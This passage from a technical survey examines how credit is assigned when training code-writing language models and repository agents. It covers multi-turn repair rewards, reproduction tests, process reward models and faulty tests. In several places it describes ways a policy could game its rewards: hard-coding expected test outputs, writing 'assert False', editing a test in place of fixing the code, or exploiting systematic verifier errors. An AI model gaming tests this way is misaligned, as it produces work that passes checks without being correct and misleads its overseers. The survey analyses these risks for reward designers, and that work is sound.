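Suppose the policy makes three attempts at `longest_run`, and all five tests count toward the reward:

- Attempt 1 starts `best` at 1 but leaves out line 7, so the program returns 1 for every list. It passes two tests, `[1,2,3]` and `[5]`.
- Attempt 2 restores line 7 and passes every test except `[]`, for which it returns 1.
- Attempt 3 starts `best` at 0 if the list is empty, and passes all five tests.

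The table shows three ways to assign credit. The discounted return of an attempt is its own pass rate, plus 0.9 times the next attempt's pass rate, plus 0.81 times the pass rate of the one after that.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Final reward only | Change in pass rate | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 | +0.4 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | +0.2 | 1.00 |

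The final reward gives a program that always returns 1 the same score as a correct one. If attempt 3 had failed a single test, all three attempts would have received 0, including the useful repair in attempt 2.

The changes in pass rate add up to the final pass rate, much as shaping rewards telescope. However, attempt 2 gets +0.4 for a wrong program only because attempt 1 was so weak. In a dialogue that went from passing four tests to passing all five, the correct second program would get just +0.2. The problem is worse if training rewards only improvement over the first attempt. The total is then 0.6 here, and the policy could raise it to 1 by starting with a program that passes no tests. Pass rate can also be a misleading measure of progress on any attempt.

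The discounted return gives the most credit to the first attempt, which is the worst program, because two more rewards follow it. A correct first attempt would end the dialogue with a return of only 1.00, so training would favour the weak one. Discounting only the final reward avoids this. The three attempts would then get 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, and an immediate solution would get 1.00. But these values depend only on the order of the attempts, not on their content.

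*ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to repair repositories in up to five rounds of revision and gives a larger reward when the first patch is correct. This preserves the model's ability to fix bugs directly while it learns to revise.

### One reward at the end of the dialogue

In RLEF, Gehring and colleagues base the main reward only on the final result. They trained Llama 3.1 models with PPO on programming-contest problems from CodeContests, allowing up to three attempts per problem. The last program gets +1 if it passes all public and private tests and −1 otherwise. They also subtract 0.2 for any response without valid code, because in early experiments the policy sometimes wrote invalid code before its final attempt.

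The value function makes one estimate before each attempt, and all tokens in the attempt share the same advantage. Leaving out the KL penalty, this is

A_k = (sum of rewards from attempt k onward) − V(dialogue before attempt k)

Suppose V is −0.4 before attempt 1, 0 before attempt 2 and 0.6 before attempt 3. If the final program is correct, the advantages are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.4. An attempt therefore gets more credit when success seemed unlikely beforehand. But an attempt that breaks a nearly correct program also gets a positive advantage if a later attempt repairs the damage. We can tell that such attempts are harmful only by averaging over many dialogues.

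RLEF greatly improved the use of repeated attempts. These are the shares of CodeContests test problems solved with a budget of three programs:

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, a dialogue was about as good as three independent programs, but after training it was better by 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 points for the large one.

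Practice on contest problems doesn't explain all of this. When Gehring and colleagues trained the 70B model on single attempts and then allowed it three, it solved 32.9%. RLEF helped less with a larger budget, perhaps because reinforcement learning made the model's programs less varied. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, RLEF raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%.

### The claim that a correct program is one attempt away

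Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that repair does not require assigning credit across attempts. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem and the program, not on what the policy wrote earlier. A perfect policy could therefore write a correct program next, however bad the previous attempts were. They call this property one-step recoverability. In their notation, the advantage of writing program y, if the policy acts perfectly afterwards, is

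A\*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max over y' of R(x, y')

where s is the dialogue so far, x is the problem and R is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. A bad attempt costs at most 1, regardless of how many attempts remain.

Their method, µCode, treats repair as imitation learning. It samples dialogues and trains a verifier to score whole programs, using test results as labels. For each problem, it finds the sampled program that the verifier scores highest, then trains the policy to write that program at every point in every dialogue about the problem. If the verifier scored attempt 3 highest in the example above, the policy would learn to write it at the start, after attempt 1 fails, and after attempt 2 fails.

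Jain and colleagues trained Llama models on 374 MBPP problems. Their main baseline, Multi-STaR, trains on dialogues that end in a correct program. With up to three attempts and one program per attempt, the scores were:

| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
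| µCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

µCode beat the untrained model in only two of the four comparisons. When the policy wrote five candidates per attempt and the public tests and verifier selected one, µCode led Multi-STaR by 2.8 and 2.1 points with the 1B model. With the 8B model, it was 0.2 points ahead on MBPP and 1.0 behind on HumanEval.

The formal argument is weaker than it looks because a dialogue earns at most 1 in total, so a single action can never lower the total reward by more than 1, even in a task that requires several actions in the right order. The important assumption is that the problem statement contains everything the policy needs to know.

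That assumption can fail. Suppose a program must read a file in an undocumented format, the policy has two attempts, and each guess about the format has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing twice succeeds about 20% of the time. If attempt 1 instead prints the first few lines of the file, the feedback reveals the format and attempt 2 is almost certain to be correct. A single-step reward gives 0 for printing and an average of 0.1 for guessing, so it trains the policy to guess. A reward at the end of the dialogue favours printing.

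Contest problems rarely require this kind of exploration, because their statements specify the input format and the rules. Ordinary programming requires it more often. Gehring and colleagues mention that a policy may have to learn platform details and library dependencies from feedback.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (*COBALT*, 2026) adopt the one-step argument but acknowledge that it can fail if information is missing, feedback is misleading or the model has misunderstood the problem. They collect dialogues of up to three attempts from a fixed model and keep only those with at least one correct program. They cut each dialogue after every attempt and train the policy with GRPO to write just the next program, using its pass rate on hidden tests as the reward. This avoids generating whole dialogues during training.

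To see when this works, they sorted 250 held-out problems by how often the fixed model's dialogues contained a correct program. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already trained on single attempts, then improved as follows:

| Dialogues with a correct program | Before COBALT | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Above 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

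The method helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, the model usually failed to write a correct program even after several attempts, although a perfect policy could have written one at any time.

Ignoring the effect on later attempts does not seem to hurt performance much on contest problems. After three revisions, a Qwen3-8B model trained with COBALT solved 34.9% of LiveCodeBench problems. Training on whole dialogues gave 33.1% with VeRPO, the weighted-test method of Wang and colleagues, and 30.5% with GRPO. The training sets differed, so Chen and colleagues do not treat these results as a controlled comparison.

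### Passing credit back to earlier attempts

*MURPHY* (2025) starts from the opposite idea, that a failed attempt can be valuable because of the feedback it produces. The policy writes eight programs for a problem, then eight revisions of each one that fails. Once all the tests have run, credit passes back from the revisions to the program they came from, by one of two rules:

max rule: credit = max( own pass rate, best credit among the revisions )

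mean rule: credit = ( own pass rate + γ · average credit of the revisions ) / 2

A program that passes immediately keeps its reward of 1. GRPO then compares the eight first programs with each other and compares each revision only with other revisions of the same program. This prevents a revision from being rated higher merely because it started from a better program.

Suppose attempt 2 of `longest_run` is one of the eight first programs. One of its revisions passes all five tests, and the other seven still pass four. The max rule gives attempt 2 a credit of 1, the same as a program that was correct from the start. With γ = 1, the mean rule gives it 0.81.

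The two rules resemble the two kinds of completion label, "any success" and the share of successes, but they use revisions instead of completions. The max rule is very lenient. If each of eight revisions has a one-in-five chance of being correct, at least one will be correct 83% of the time.

Neither rule checks whether the feedback was useful. If the policy ignored the feedback and wrote a correct program from scratch, the failed attempt would get the same credit. Isolating the attempt's contribution would require comparing its revisions with fresh programs for the same problem. Copying is also a risk, because the same test suite supplies both the feedback and the reward during training. A revision that hard-codes the expected outputs could earn full reward, and the failed attempt before it would get credit too.

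The main baseline, GRPO-MT, gives every attempt in a dialogue the final reward. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Medium, one attempt | Medium, up to five | Hard, one attempt | Hard, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3% | 61.7% | 10.8% | 19.2% |
| GRPO-MT | 47.9% | 60.6% | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| µCode | 52.8% | 63.2% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
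| MURPHY, max rule | 51.1% | 67.6% | 14.3% | 24.3% |

With five attempts, MURPHY did better than both other training methods. Its lead over the untrained model was about the same after five attempts as after one on medium problems (5.9 points versus 5.8), but grew from 3.6 to 5.1 points on hard problems. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's first programs as well as its repairs.

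The largest gain that *MURPHY* reports, 6.2 points on HumanEval with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against the untrained model. That model was the strongest competitor only because GRPO-MT and µCode had both made OLMo 2 worse. With OLMo 2, the max rule gave 52.2% and the mean rule 41.9%, whereas with Qwen3-1.7B the two rules differed by only one point.

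### Searching over attempts without training

Attempt-level scores can also guide a search while the model's weights stay fixed. The method of Yu and colleagues, called ORPS, keeps the K most promising attempts and repeats these steps:

1. For each of the K attempts, the model reasons about what to change and writes N new programs. A change may be a small repair or a different algorithm.
2. The system runs each program on unit tests and measures its speed, length and complexity. A weighted sum of these results is the outcome score.
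3. The same model reads the reasoning, code and measurements, writes a critique and assigns a process score.
4. The search ranks the programs by α · process score + (1 − α) · outcome score and keeps the best K for the next round.

A greedy solution and a dynamic-programming solution can therefore both survive until the results favour one of them.

On LBPP, a benchmark of 162 difficult problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 59.9% with ORPS, using tests it wrote itself. It solved 53.1% with best-of-N selection and 37.7% with Reflexion, which repeatedly revises a single program. ORPS reached 77.8% when it could search with the benchmark's own tests, but those tests also determined the final score, so this result partly measures how well the search can satisfy known tests. On the easier MBPP, best-of-N selection solved 82.9%, compared with 76.7% for ORPS with self-written tests.

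A search could outperform simpler methods just by calling the model more often, so Yu and colleagues also compared methods with equal numbers of calls. With 100 calls per problem, ORPS solved 64.2% of LBPP, compared with 39.5% for Reflexion and 54.3% for REx, which divides its calls between repairs and new programs. ORPS also beat trained process reward models in this comparison.

Removing the execution results lowered the ORPS score from 59.9% to 43.8%, while removing the written reasoning lowered it only to 55.6%. The search uses execution results both to guide the next programs and to choose which programs to keep, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

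### Using feedback or trying again

A second attempt can succeed by luck, so improvement over several attempts does not prove that a model uses the feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates three assumptions that people often make together: that seeing the failed program helps, that test results add useful information, and that repair works better than using the same budget to generate new programs.

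For small models without special training, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) casts doubt on all three. It compared real feedback, placebo feedback and fresh sampling for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gains from real feedback over the placebo were 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them statistically significant. The two smaller models did 6.1 and 6.9 points worse with placebo feedback than with fresh sampling, so seeing their own failed programs apparently hurt their performance. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) is more favourable to feedback. It cites a placebo-controlled study of small models for the view that a failing test helps by providing a counterexample.

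Larger models probably benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair matched or beat independent sampling on HumanEval for three stronger models, but not for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the repair runs always used the most probable next token, while the independent attempts were sampled randomly, so feedback was not the only difference between them.

In a more direct test from the RLEF experiments, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with the results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models repaired far fewer errors, and their pass@1 fell, especially when they had many attempts. Pass@10 fell only slightly. The models had therefore learned to use feedback to make targeted repairs, but also to vary their programs enough that one of ten dialogues often succeeded even with irrelevant feedback. Before training, they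 often resubmitted the same program despite the reported errors.

Chen and colleagues also swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that correct programs appeared to fail. Over eight revisions, the score of a Qwen3-8B model trained with COBALT fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. If the model had written a fresh program each time, its score would have stayed roughly the same, so it must have been acting on the false results. When they added such examples to the training data, the score rose by 2.8 points over the same number of revisions, to 50.5%. But the model's score on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was correct, fell slightly, which they attribute to the model following feedback less readily.

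## Step rewards for agents that work on whole repositories

In multi-turn repair, each attempt is a complete program that the tests can grade, but an agent that works on a whole repository may take a hundred actions before it has anything to submit. It starts with a copy of the code and an issue report, in which a user describes a bug or requests a feature. The agent searches, reads, edits and runs code, then submits a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue and whether existing features still work, and the reward is usually binary.

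An outcome reward gives an agent very little feedback for a long piece of work. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that averaged between 66 and 77 steps per task. In *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), only 12.5% of runs fitted into 32,000 tokens, while 88.3% fitted into 64,000. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, opening the right file gets the same credit as an edit that broke the build in the same run.

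### Three checks before the verdict

Suppose `longest_run` is part of a repository, and a user reports that it returns 0 for lists with no equal neighbours. An agent would typically find the file, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the function, and run the new and existing tests. A training system can check several of these steps as they happen.

The easiest check is whether the agent has opened a file that the real fix changed. Training tasks usually include that fix (the reference patch), so the check needs no judgment. But finding the file is only a small part of the work. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained only on test results viewed a relevant file before their first edit in 73% of runs, but such agents solved only about a third of the tasks. An agent can also pass the check by opening every file, so any reward for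 it should be small and given only once.

Existing tests catch edits that break working features, but rewarding an agent directly for passing them gives it an incentive to change very little, as in the CodeLift experiments. It works better to make passing these tests a condition for other rewards.

A reproduction test is the most informative of the three because it concerns the reported bug itself. It should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Running it before and after an edit has four possible outcomes:

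| Before the edit | After the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The edit changed the behaviour that the test checks |
| Fails | Fails | The edit did not fix the bug, or the test expects the wrong result |
| Passes | Passes | The test does not reproduce the bug |
| Passes | Fails | The edit broke something, or the test expects the buggy result |

The agent should earn a reward only when a test goes from failing to passing. If a failing test were enough, the agent could earn the reward by writing `assert False`. The test also has to stay the same between the failing and passing runs, or the agent could change the test instead of fixing the code.

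### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

Even a change from failing to passing can reward a wrong patch. Suppose the agent chooses the empty list as the simplest list with no equal neighbours, and writes a test that expects 1. The correct answer for an empty list is 0, which `longest_run` already returns. This table compares that test with three others, on the original code and after two different edits to line 2:

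| Test | Original code | `best = 1` (wrong) | `best = 1 if xs else 0` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `longest_run([1,2,3]) == 1` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `longest_run([]) == 1` | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| `longest_run([1,1,2]) == 2` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `longest_run([]) == 0` | Passes | Fails | Passes |

If the reproduction test is `longest_run([]) == 1`, the agent gets a reward for the wrong edit but not for the correct one. Training would then reinforce both the bad repair and the habit of writing such tests.

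A test can also fail without reaching the bug. If it imports `longest_run` from a module that does not exist, it fails on the original code with an import error, and a patch that only adds the missing module can make it pass. The error message is enough to identify this case, because a test that reproduced the bug would fail when `longest_run` returned 0 instead of the expected 1. It would not be enough to identify the empty-list test as faulty, because that test fails in the same way as a real reproduction.

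A more reliable safeguard is to run the test on the code with the reference patch applied. The empty-list test fails there, so the training system can reject it. But a valid test may still be too weak, as with `longest_run([1,2,3]) == 1`, which reproduces the bug but still accepts `best = 1`. If the repository already has the test `longest_run([]) == 0`, that test would catch the mistake. Otherwise only the hidden tests can, so the reward for passing a reproduction test should stay well below the reward for solving the task. All of this assumes stable tests, since an unstable test can go from failing to passing without any edit.

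### Selecting patches and training test writers

Researchers first used generated reproduction tests to choose among finished patches. *SWT-Bench* (2024) measures how well models turn issue reports into tests that fail on the buggy code and pass after the real fix. In its experiments, filtering patches from the repair agent SWE-agent with such tests doubled precision, the share of remaining patches that were correct. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combined model-written tests with a learned scorer that does not run the code. Each method alone levelled off at about 43% on SWE-bench Verified, while the two together reached 51%.

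The tests seem to help less with stronger agents. Shum and colleagues compared several ways of choosing one of 32 runs per task. Selection with generated reproduction tests, as in the system Agentless, raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% for a single run to 52.6%, but lowered the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 65.0%. A newer test-based selector reached 54.6% and 67.6%, and Shum and colleagues' own learned scorer reached 62.0% and 74.6%. They had a reason to favor their own scorer, but the drop below the single-run score suggests that many of the generated tests were wrong or too weak. A reward based on such tests would have the same faults.

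Better test writers would make the reward more useful. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, from October 2026, trains a step-level PRM for test generation.

Step labels make sense here because a test can fail to expose a bug for different reasons, which an outcome reward does not distinguish. `longest_run([1,1,2]) == 2` has the right expected value, but its input does not trigger the bug. `longest_run([]) == 1` has the wrong expected value, and its input does not trigger the bug either. With a reference patch, a program can check the input and the expected value separately. It can run the input on the buggy and the fixed code to see whether the results differ, which they do for `[1,2,3]` but not for `[1,1,2]` or `[]`, and then compare the expected value with the fixed code's result. A learned PRM could also judge the reasoning behind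 these choices, which cannot be checked by running code.

### Scoring a whole run

The best-documented reward models for repository agents score the agent's run more broadly instead of using reproduction tests as separate rewards. Several have "process" in their name or description, but in all four of the training experiments below, every token in a run receives the same advantage. These rewards can therefore differ between failed runs, which helps with sparsity, but they do not assign credit to individual actions within a run.

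Han and colleagues have a model write a rubric for each issue. The rubric lists the files and functions likely to matter, the kind of edit needed and a reasonable number of steps, along with general criteria such as not repeating a failed check. A reward model scores how well a run meets each criterion, and the weighted total s lies between 0 and 1. They call the scorer a process reward model, but during training it scores only finished runs. It learned from pairs of runs in which either one had passed the tests and the other had failed, or a language model, MiniMax 2.5, had picked the one with the better process.

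The reward combines s with the test result:

R = (1 − γ) · s, if the run fails

R = γ + (1 − γ) · s, if it passes

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.8, for example, failed runs score between 0 and 0.2 and passing runs between 0.8 and 1, so a passing run always outranks a failed one.

Wu and colleagues provide the same guarantee without training a reward model. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the policy compares pairs of its own runs on the same task. Both runs in a pair have the same test result, and the policy gets the reference patch as context for the comparison, though not while it works on the task. A statistical model turns these preferences into a score q between −1 and 1 for each run, and the reward is

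R = a_0 · q, if the run fails

R = 1 + a_1 · q, if it passes

Passing runs get higher rewards than failed runs as long as a_0 + a_1 is less than 1. In the main experiments, a_0 was 0.15 and a_1 was 0, so failed runs got rewards between −0.15 and 0.15, and every passing run got 1.

These bounds fix the order of the rewards but don't necessarily limit the size of the updates. If all the runs in a group fail, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − γ or a_0, so small differences in score can produce large advantages, as they can in ReCode. Wu and colleagues set scores near the group's average to zero, which prevents this for those runs but not for runs with scores further from the average.

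Shum and colleagues' scorer reads a whole run and predicts only whether it solved the task, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO. The hidden tests supplied the scorer's labels, so it is an outcome reward model. When the agent is trained, the score is added to 1 if the run passes the tests, to 0 if it fails, and to −0.5 if the agent does not finish. This again lets the reward distinguish between runs with the same test result.

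They also found that a scorer can be good at selecting patches and still ruin training. Two early versions improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as the reward, one led to steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which run ranks highest, whereas training uses the score of every run. The scorer that failed was less likely to rank a solved run above an unsolved one, and its scores matched actual success rates much less closely, with about three times the calibration error.

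### Step labels averaged into one reward

*FLARE* (2026) labels individual steps as safe, trivial (a minor mistake) or critical. For failed runs, a language model compares the agent's patch with the reference patch and traces the error back to the earliest step that introduced it. For successful runs, the method inserts an error at an important step and lets the agent continue several times. It labels the step critical if the agent rarely recovers, and trivial otherwise. Like completion labels, these labels depend on the policy that generates the continuations.

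A model with 4 billion parameters learns to produce the labels and an explanation from only the task and the steps so far. Three software engineers and GPT-5 checked 608 of the explanations used to train it and found the wrong severity in 6.1%.

To turn a label into a reward, *FLARE* uses the measured success rates of runs continued from similar steps. It then adjusts the reward for position, for how common the action is in the run, and for repeated errors. The position weight at step t of T is

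(1 + log t) / (1 + log T)

In a 60-step run, using natural logarithms, the weight is about 0.51 at step 5 and 0.92 at step 40. Early mistakes therefore count less than late ones in the reward, even though the labelling method is meant to find the earliest cause of a failure.

The formula averages the step rewards over the run and adds the result to the test reward. Unlike the methods with fixed bounds, it does not guarantee that passing runs outrank failed ones. The penalty multiplier for a recurring type of error grows with the square of its count and reaches 11 at the fifth occurrence, so a passing run that keeps repeating an error could rank below a failed run with few errors.

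The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when only the reward differs:

| Scorer | What it scores in training | Source of labels | Tests only | Tests and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 4B | Finished run, using a rubric | Test results and MiniMax 2.5 | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Han and colleagues, 30B | Finished run, using a rubric | Test results and MiniMax 2.5 | 61.1% | 63.5% |
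| *FLARE* | Steps, averaged over the run | Error tracing and inserted errors | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Shum and colleagues | Finished run | Test results | 51.8% | 54.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 14B, 400 steps | Failed runs, in pairs | The policy's own comparisons | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 32B | Failed runs, in pairs | The policy's own comparisons | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The gains range from 1.1 to 3.0 points, or roughly 5 to 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The smallest is less than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7 points, which comes from evaluating one trained model three times and so does not include variation between training runs. The gain for the 4-billion-parameter model is also partly due to a weak baseline. Training on test results alone lowered its score from 37.8% to 36.2%, and the rubric version ended only 1.1 points above the starting model.

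The gains are at least consistent across methods. *FLARE* also improved results on three other benchmarks, by 2.7 to 4.5 points. As a control, Wu and colleagues gave failed runs random extra rewards of the same size. After the same amount of training, this gave 30.9%, compared with 31.0% for tests alone and 33.2% for their method, so the ranking itself matters.

But the largest gain came from a scorer that used no process labels. The models and training data differ too much for a fair comparison of the methods. Still, these experiments do not show that judging an agent's process helps more than a well-calibrated estimate of whether the agent succeeded.

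### Where scores act on individual steps

The same scorers evaluate individual steps when they guide an agent as it works or help create examples for it to imitate. Some of the gains from these uses are larger.

At inference, Han and colleagues have the policy propose several next actions, and the scorer picks one before any of them runs. This raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Choosing among several complete runs instead gave 69.9% and required about three times as many executions in the environment. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points from step-level selection, perhaps because it proposed fewer good actions.

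They also used step checks to create training examples. A teacher model proposed several actions at each step, and the system tried each one in a separate copy of the repository. It scored each action on whether it improved the test results, moved closer to the relevant functions, matched the known repair or revealed useful information, then subtracted penalties for length and repetition. The highest-scoring action became the next step of the example. This scoring was possible because the bugs were artificial, so their locations and repairs were known.

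The smaller model solved 37.8% of tasks after imitating these examples, compared with 33.6% after imitating ordinary successful runs. The larger model solved 59.2%, compared with 56.4%. Both also took about 10% fewer steps. For the smaller model, the 4.2-point gain was larger than any later gain from reinforcement learning.

When its model labels the last completed step critical, *FLARE* gives the agent an explanation and has it choose its next action again. One guided run solved 14.1% of the tasks that agents had failed at first, compared with 7.8% for one fresh run and 13.7% for five. Returning the agent to the first risky step without an explanation solved only 0.5%, so locating the error was of little use by itself.

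The reported fivefold saving in tokens is less impressive because the calculation leaves out the tokens that the reward model reads and writes. It also includes the original failed run in the token count for the five fresh runs but not in the count for the guided one.

The scores also helped select which runs to imitate. Training on the 3,000 highest-scoring of 18,000 runs gave an average of 34.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 28.9% for a random selection. However, about 65% of the 18,000 runs had failed, so a random selection would contain mostly failures. Part of the gain may come from including more successful runs, which the test results could have identified without the scores. A random selection from the passing runs would have been a better baseline.

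### Passes reached by a poor process

Selecting passing runs has its own weakness, because some agents reach a working patch by a poor route. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It classified 10.7% as lucky passes, in which the agent retried blindly, broke and repaired the same code, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. Another 69.1% were solid but imperfect, and 20.2% were ideal. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

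Each run is compared with a graph that merges at least five other successful runs on the same task, where each branch is a route that worked. The score measures how much of a known route the run covers and whether the run moves sensibly from exploring to editing to checking. The threshold for a lucky pass came from a separate set of runs, and the 10.7% would change with a different threshold.

The 122 lucky passes also include several quite different things:

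| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run without verification | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Without the 15 valid approaches, the share falls to 9.4%. The 41 partial fixes mainly reflect a problem with the tests, since a more complete suite would have rejected them.

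An outcome reward reinforces every step of a run that passes by luck, including the blind retries, but it is unclear whether correcting this would make agents solve more tasks. When Wu and colleagues ranked only the passing runs, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 32.0%, but the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Ranking both passing and failed runs was no better than ranking failed runs alone. Preferring a tidier process may be worthwhile mainly because it saves time and money. In Han and colleagues' experiments, for example, the rubric reward reduced token use by about 10%.

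### Do milestones punish valid alternatives?

A reward for good process can easily become a reward for one style of work. The clearest example comes from Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, which introduces ProcGrep, a library for searching records of agents' actions. One use of it is to award points for milestones written by hand:

| Milestone | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
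| Any edit | +0.15 |
| A test run within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
| Submission | +0.10 |
| A test run before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| No search or file read before the first edit | −0.05 |

This scheme needs no labels or reward model. Oderinwale applied it to existing runs as an illustration but did not train an agent with it, so any gain over outcome rewards is unmeasured.

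None of the points depend on what an action achieves. An agent that reads two irrelevant files, makes a useless edit, runs a test, ignores the result and submits gets 0.60 out of a possible 0.70. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of stages, averaged 0.60 and solved 40.7% of its tasks, while Claude 4 averaged 0.345 and solved 59.0%. Across the nine agents scored, the rank correlation between points and tasks solved is 0.12.

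Claude 4 lost most of its points because the library detected no test runs shortly after its edits. That may partly reflect how the library classifies shell commands, but the result also depends heavily on which working style is rewarded. In Oderinwale's comparison, Claude 4 scored 0.200 and GPT-4o scored 0.562 when the scheme rewarded alternating between edits and tests, but they scored 0.692 and 0.399 respectively when it rewarded going straight from editing to submission.

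The worry about style is therefore justified when milestones reward habits, but less so when they reward results. Either one-line repair of `longest_run` makes a correct reproduction test pass, as would a complete rewrite of the function. Requiring the agent to write that test would still favour one way of working, but the training system can avoid this by running its own hidden reproduction test after each edit.

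Treating all successful runs alike also helps. Even if passing runs always outrank failed ones, the rubric reward gives the least conventional run a negative advantage when every run in the group passes. Setting a_1 = 0, as Wu and colleagues do in their main experiments, gives that run the same reward as the others. If a method does compare successful runs, using several references reduces the bias toward one route. Even with several references, 15 of the runs that Sahoo and colleagues flagged as lucky were valid alternatives.

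Failed runs are harder to score fairly, because a judge that has the reference patch may underrate an agent that was one small repair away from a different correct solution. Similarly, EGCA can penalize a line because the reference initializes a variable differently. Researchers could measure this bias by collecting such near misses and checking whether the judge ranks them below failed runs that merely resemble the reference. None of these studies reports such a test.

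## How sparse, wrong and flaky tests corrupt step labels

Most step labels and rewards for code depend on tests, and tests can be wrong. A suite with too few tests can accept a wrong program (a false pass). A mistaken or over-strict test can reject a correct program (a false failure). A flaky test can cause either error because its result can change between runs of the same code.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, also separates random errors from systematic ones. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format, so a policy can learn to trigger it, unlike a random error. Flaky tests cause mostly random errors. Missing and mistaken tests cause systematic ones, because the same program gets the same wrong verdict every time.

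### One program and three kinds of fault

If the suite for `longest_run` contained only its first three tests, `[1,1,2]`, `[4,4,4]` and `[]`, the program would pass all three and its mistake would go undetected.

Now suppose the suite has all five inputs, but the test for `[]` expects 1, like the faulty reproduction test in the agent example. Correct programs then fail, while a version with `best = 1` on line 2 passes everything.

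Finally, suppose the suite has 20 valid tests that each fail wrongly in 1% of runs. A correct program then passes all of them in a single run only 82% of the time (0.99^20). The table shows how each fault affects four kinds of label:

| Source of the label | Only three tests | Mistaken test for `[]` | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | All ten lines of `longest_run` get +1 | The correct line `best = 1 if xs else 0` may get −1 | The last line of a correct program can get −1 |
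| Edited reference solution | Changing line 2 to `best = 0` gets a positive label | Changing line 2 to `best = 1` gets a positive label | A harmless edit can get a negative label |
| Trace comparison | `longest_run` counts as correct, so no fault is located | A correct program fails, but may not differ from the reference | The method looks for a fault in a correct program |
| Change in pass rate | A repair for `[5]` earns nothing | Correcting `best = 1` costs 0.2 | An edit with no effect can seem to help or hurt |

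Static checks are unaffected because they don't use tests.

Step-level methods can also concentrate the penalty from a wrong verdict on one part of a program. If a correct program fails a flaky test, GRPO spreads the negative advantage evenly over its tokens, while EGCA, which compares traces, puts the whole penalty on one span even though the code there is correct.

### How completion labels amplify false passes

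Dai and colleagues label a prefix +1 if any of up to 20 completions passes the tests, so one wrong completion that passes is enough to mislabel a prefix with no correct completions. If each wrong completion has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Binary search makes this worse. If a ten-line program is lost from line 2 onward, the search has to label the prefixes ending at lines 5 and 2 as lost, and it labels both correctly only 45% of the time.

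Labels based on the share of completions that pass do not have this problem. With the same tests, a lost prefix would get an average label of 0.02 instead of 0.

False failures matter less under the "any of 20" rule, because one correct completion that passes is enough for a +1 label. Suppose correct completions pass only 82% of the time. If half of all completions are correct, the label is still almost certain to be +1. If only 5% are correct, the chance that no correct completion passes is 43%, up from 36% with sampling error alone.

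The 33% figure assumes that false passes are independent, but they often aren't. A policy tends to repeat the same wrong ending, and a weak test suite accepts it each time. In the extreme case, the 2% average could come from one problem in fifty whose tests accept every wrong program. Only 2% of lost prefixes would then be mislabeled, but they would include every lost prefix for that problem, and sampling more completions would not help.

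### Runs that differ without a fault

Traces can differ, even between two runs of the same program, for reasons unrelated to correctness, including the clock, random seeds and the order in which the program visits the elements of a set. Python normally chooses new hash values for strings each time it starts, so a loop over a set of strings can visit them in a different order on each run.

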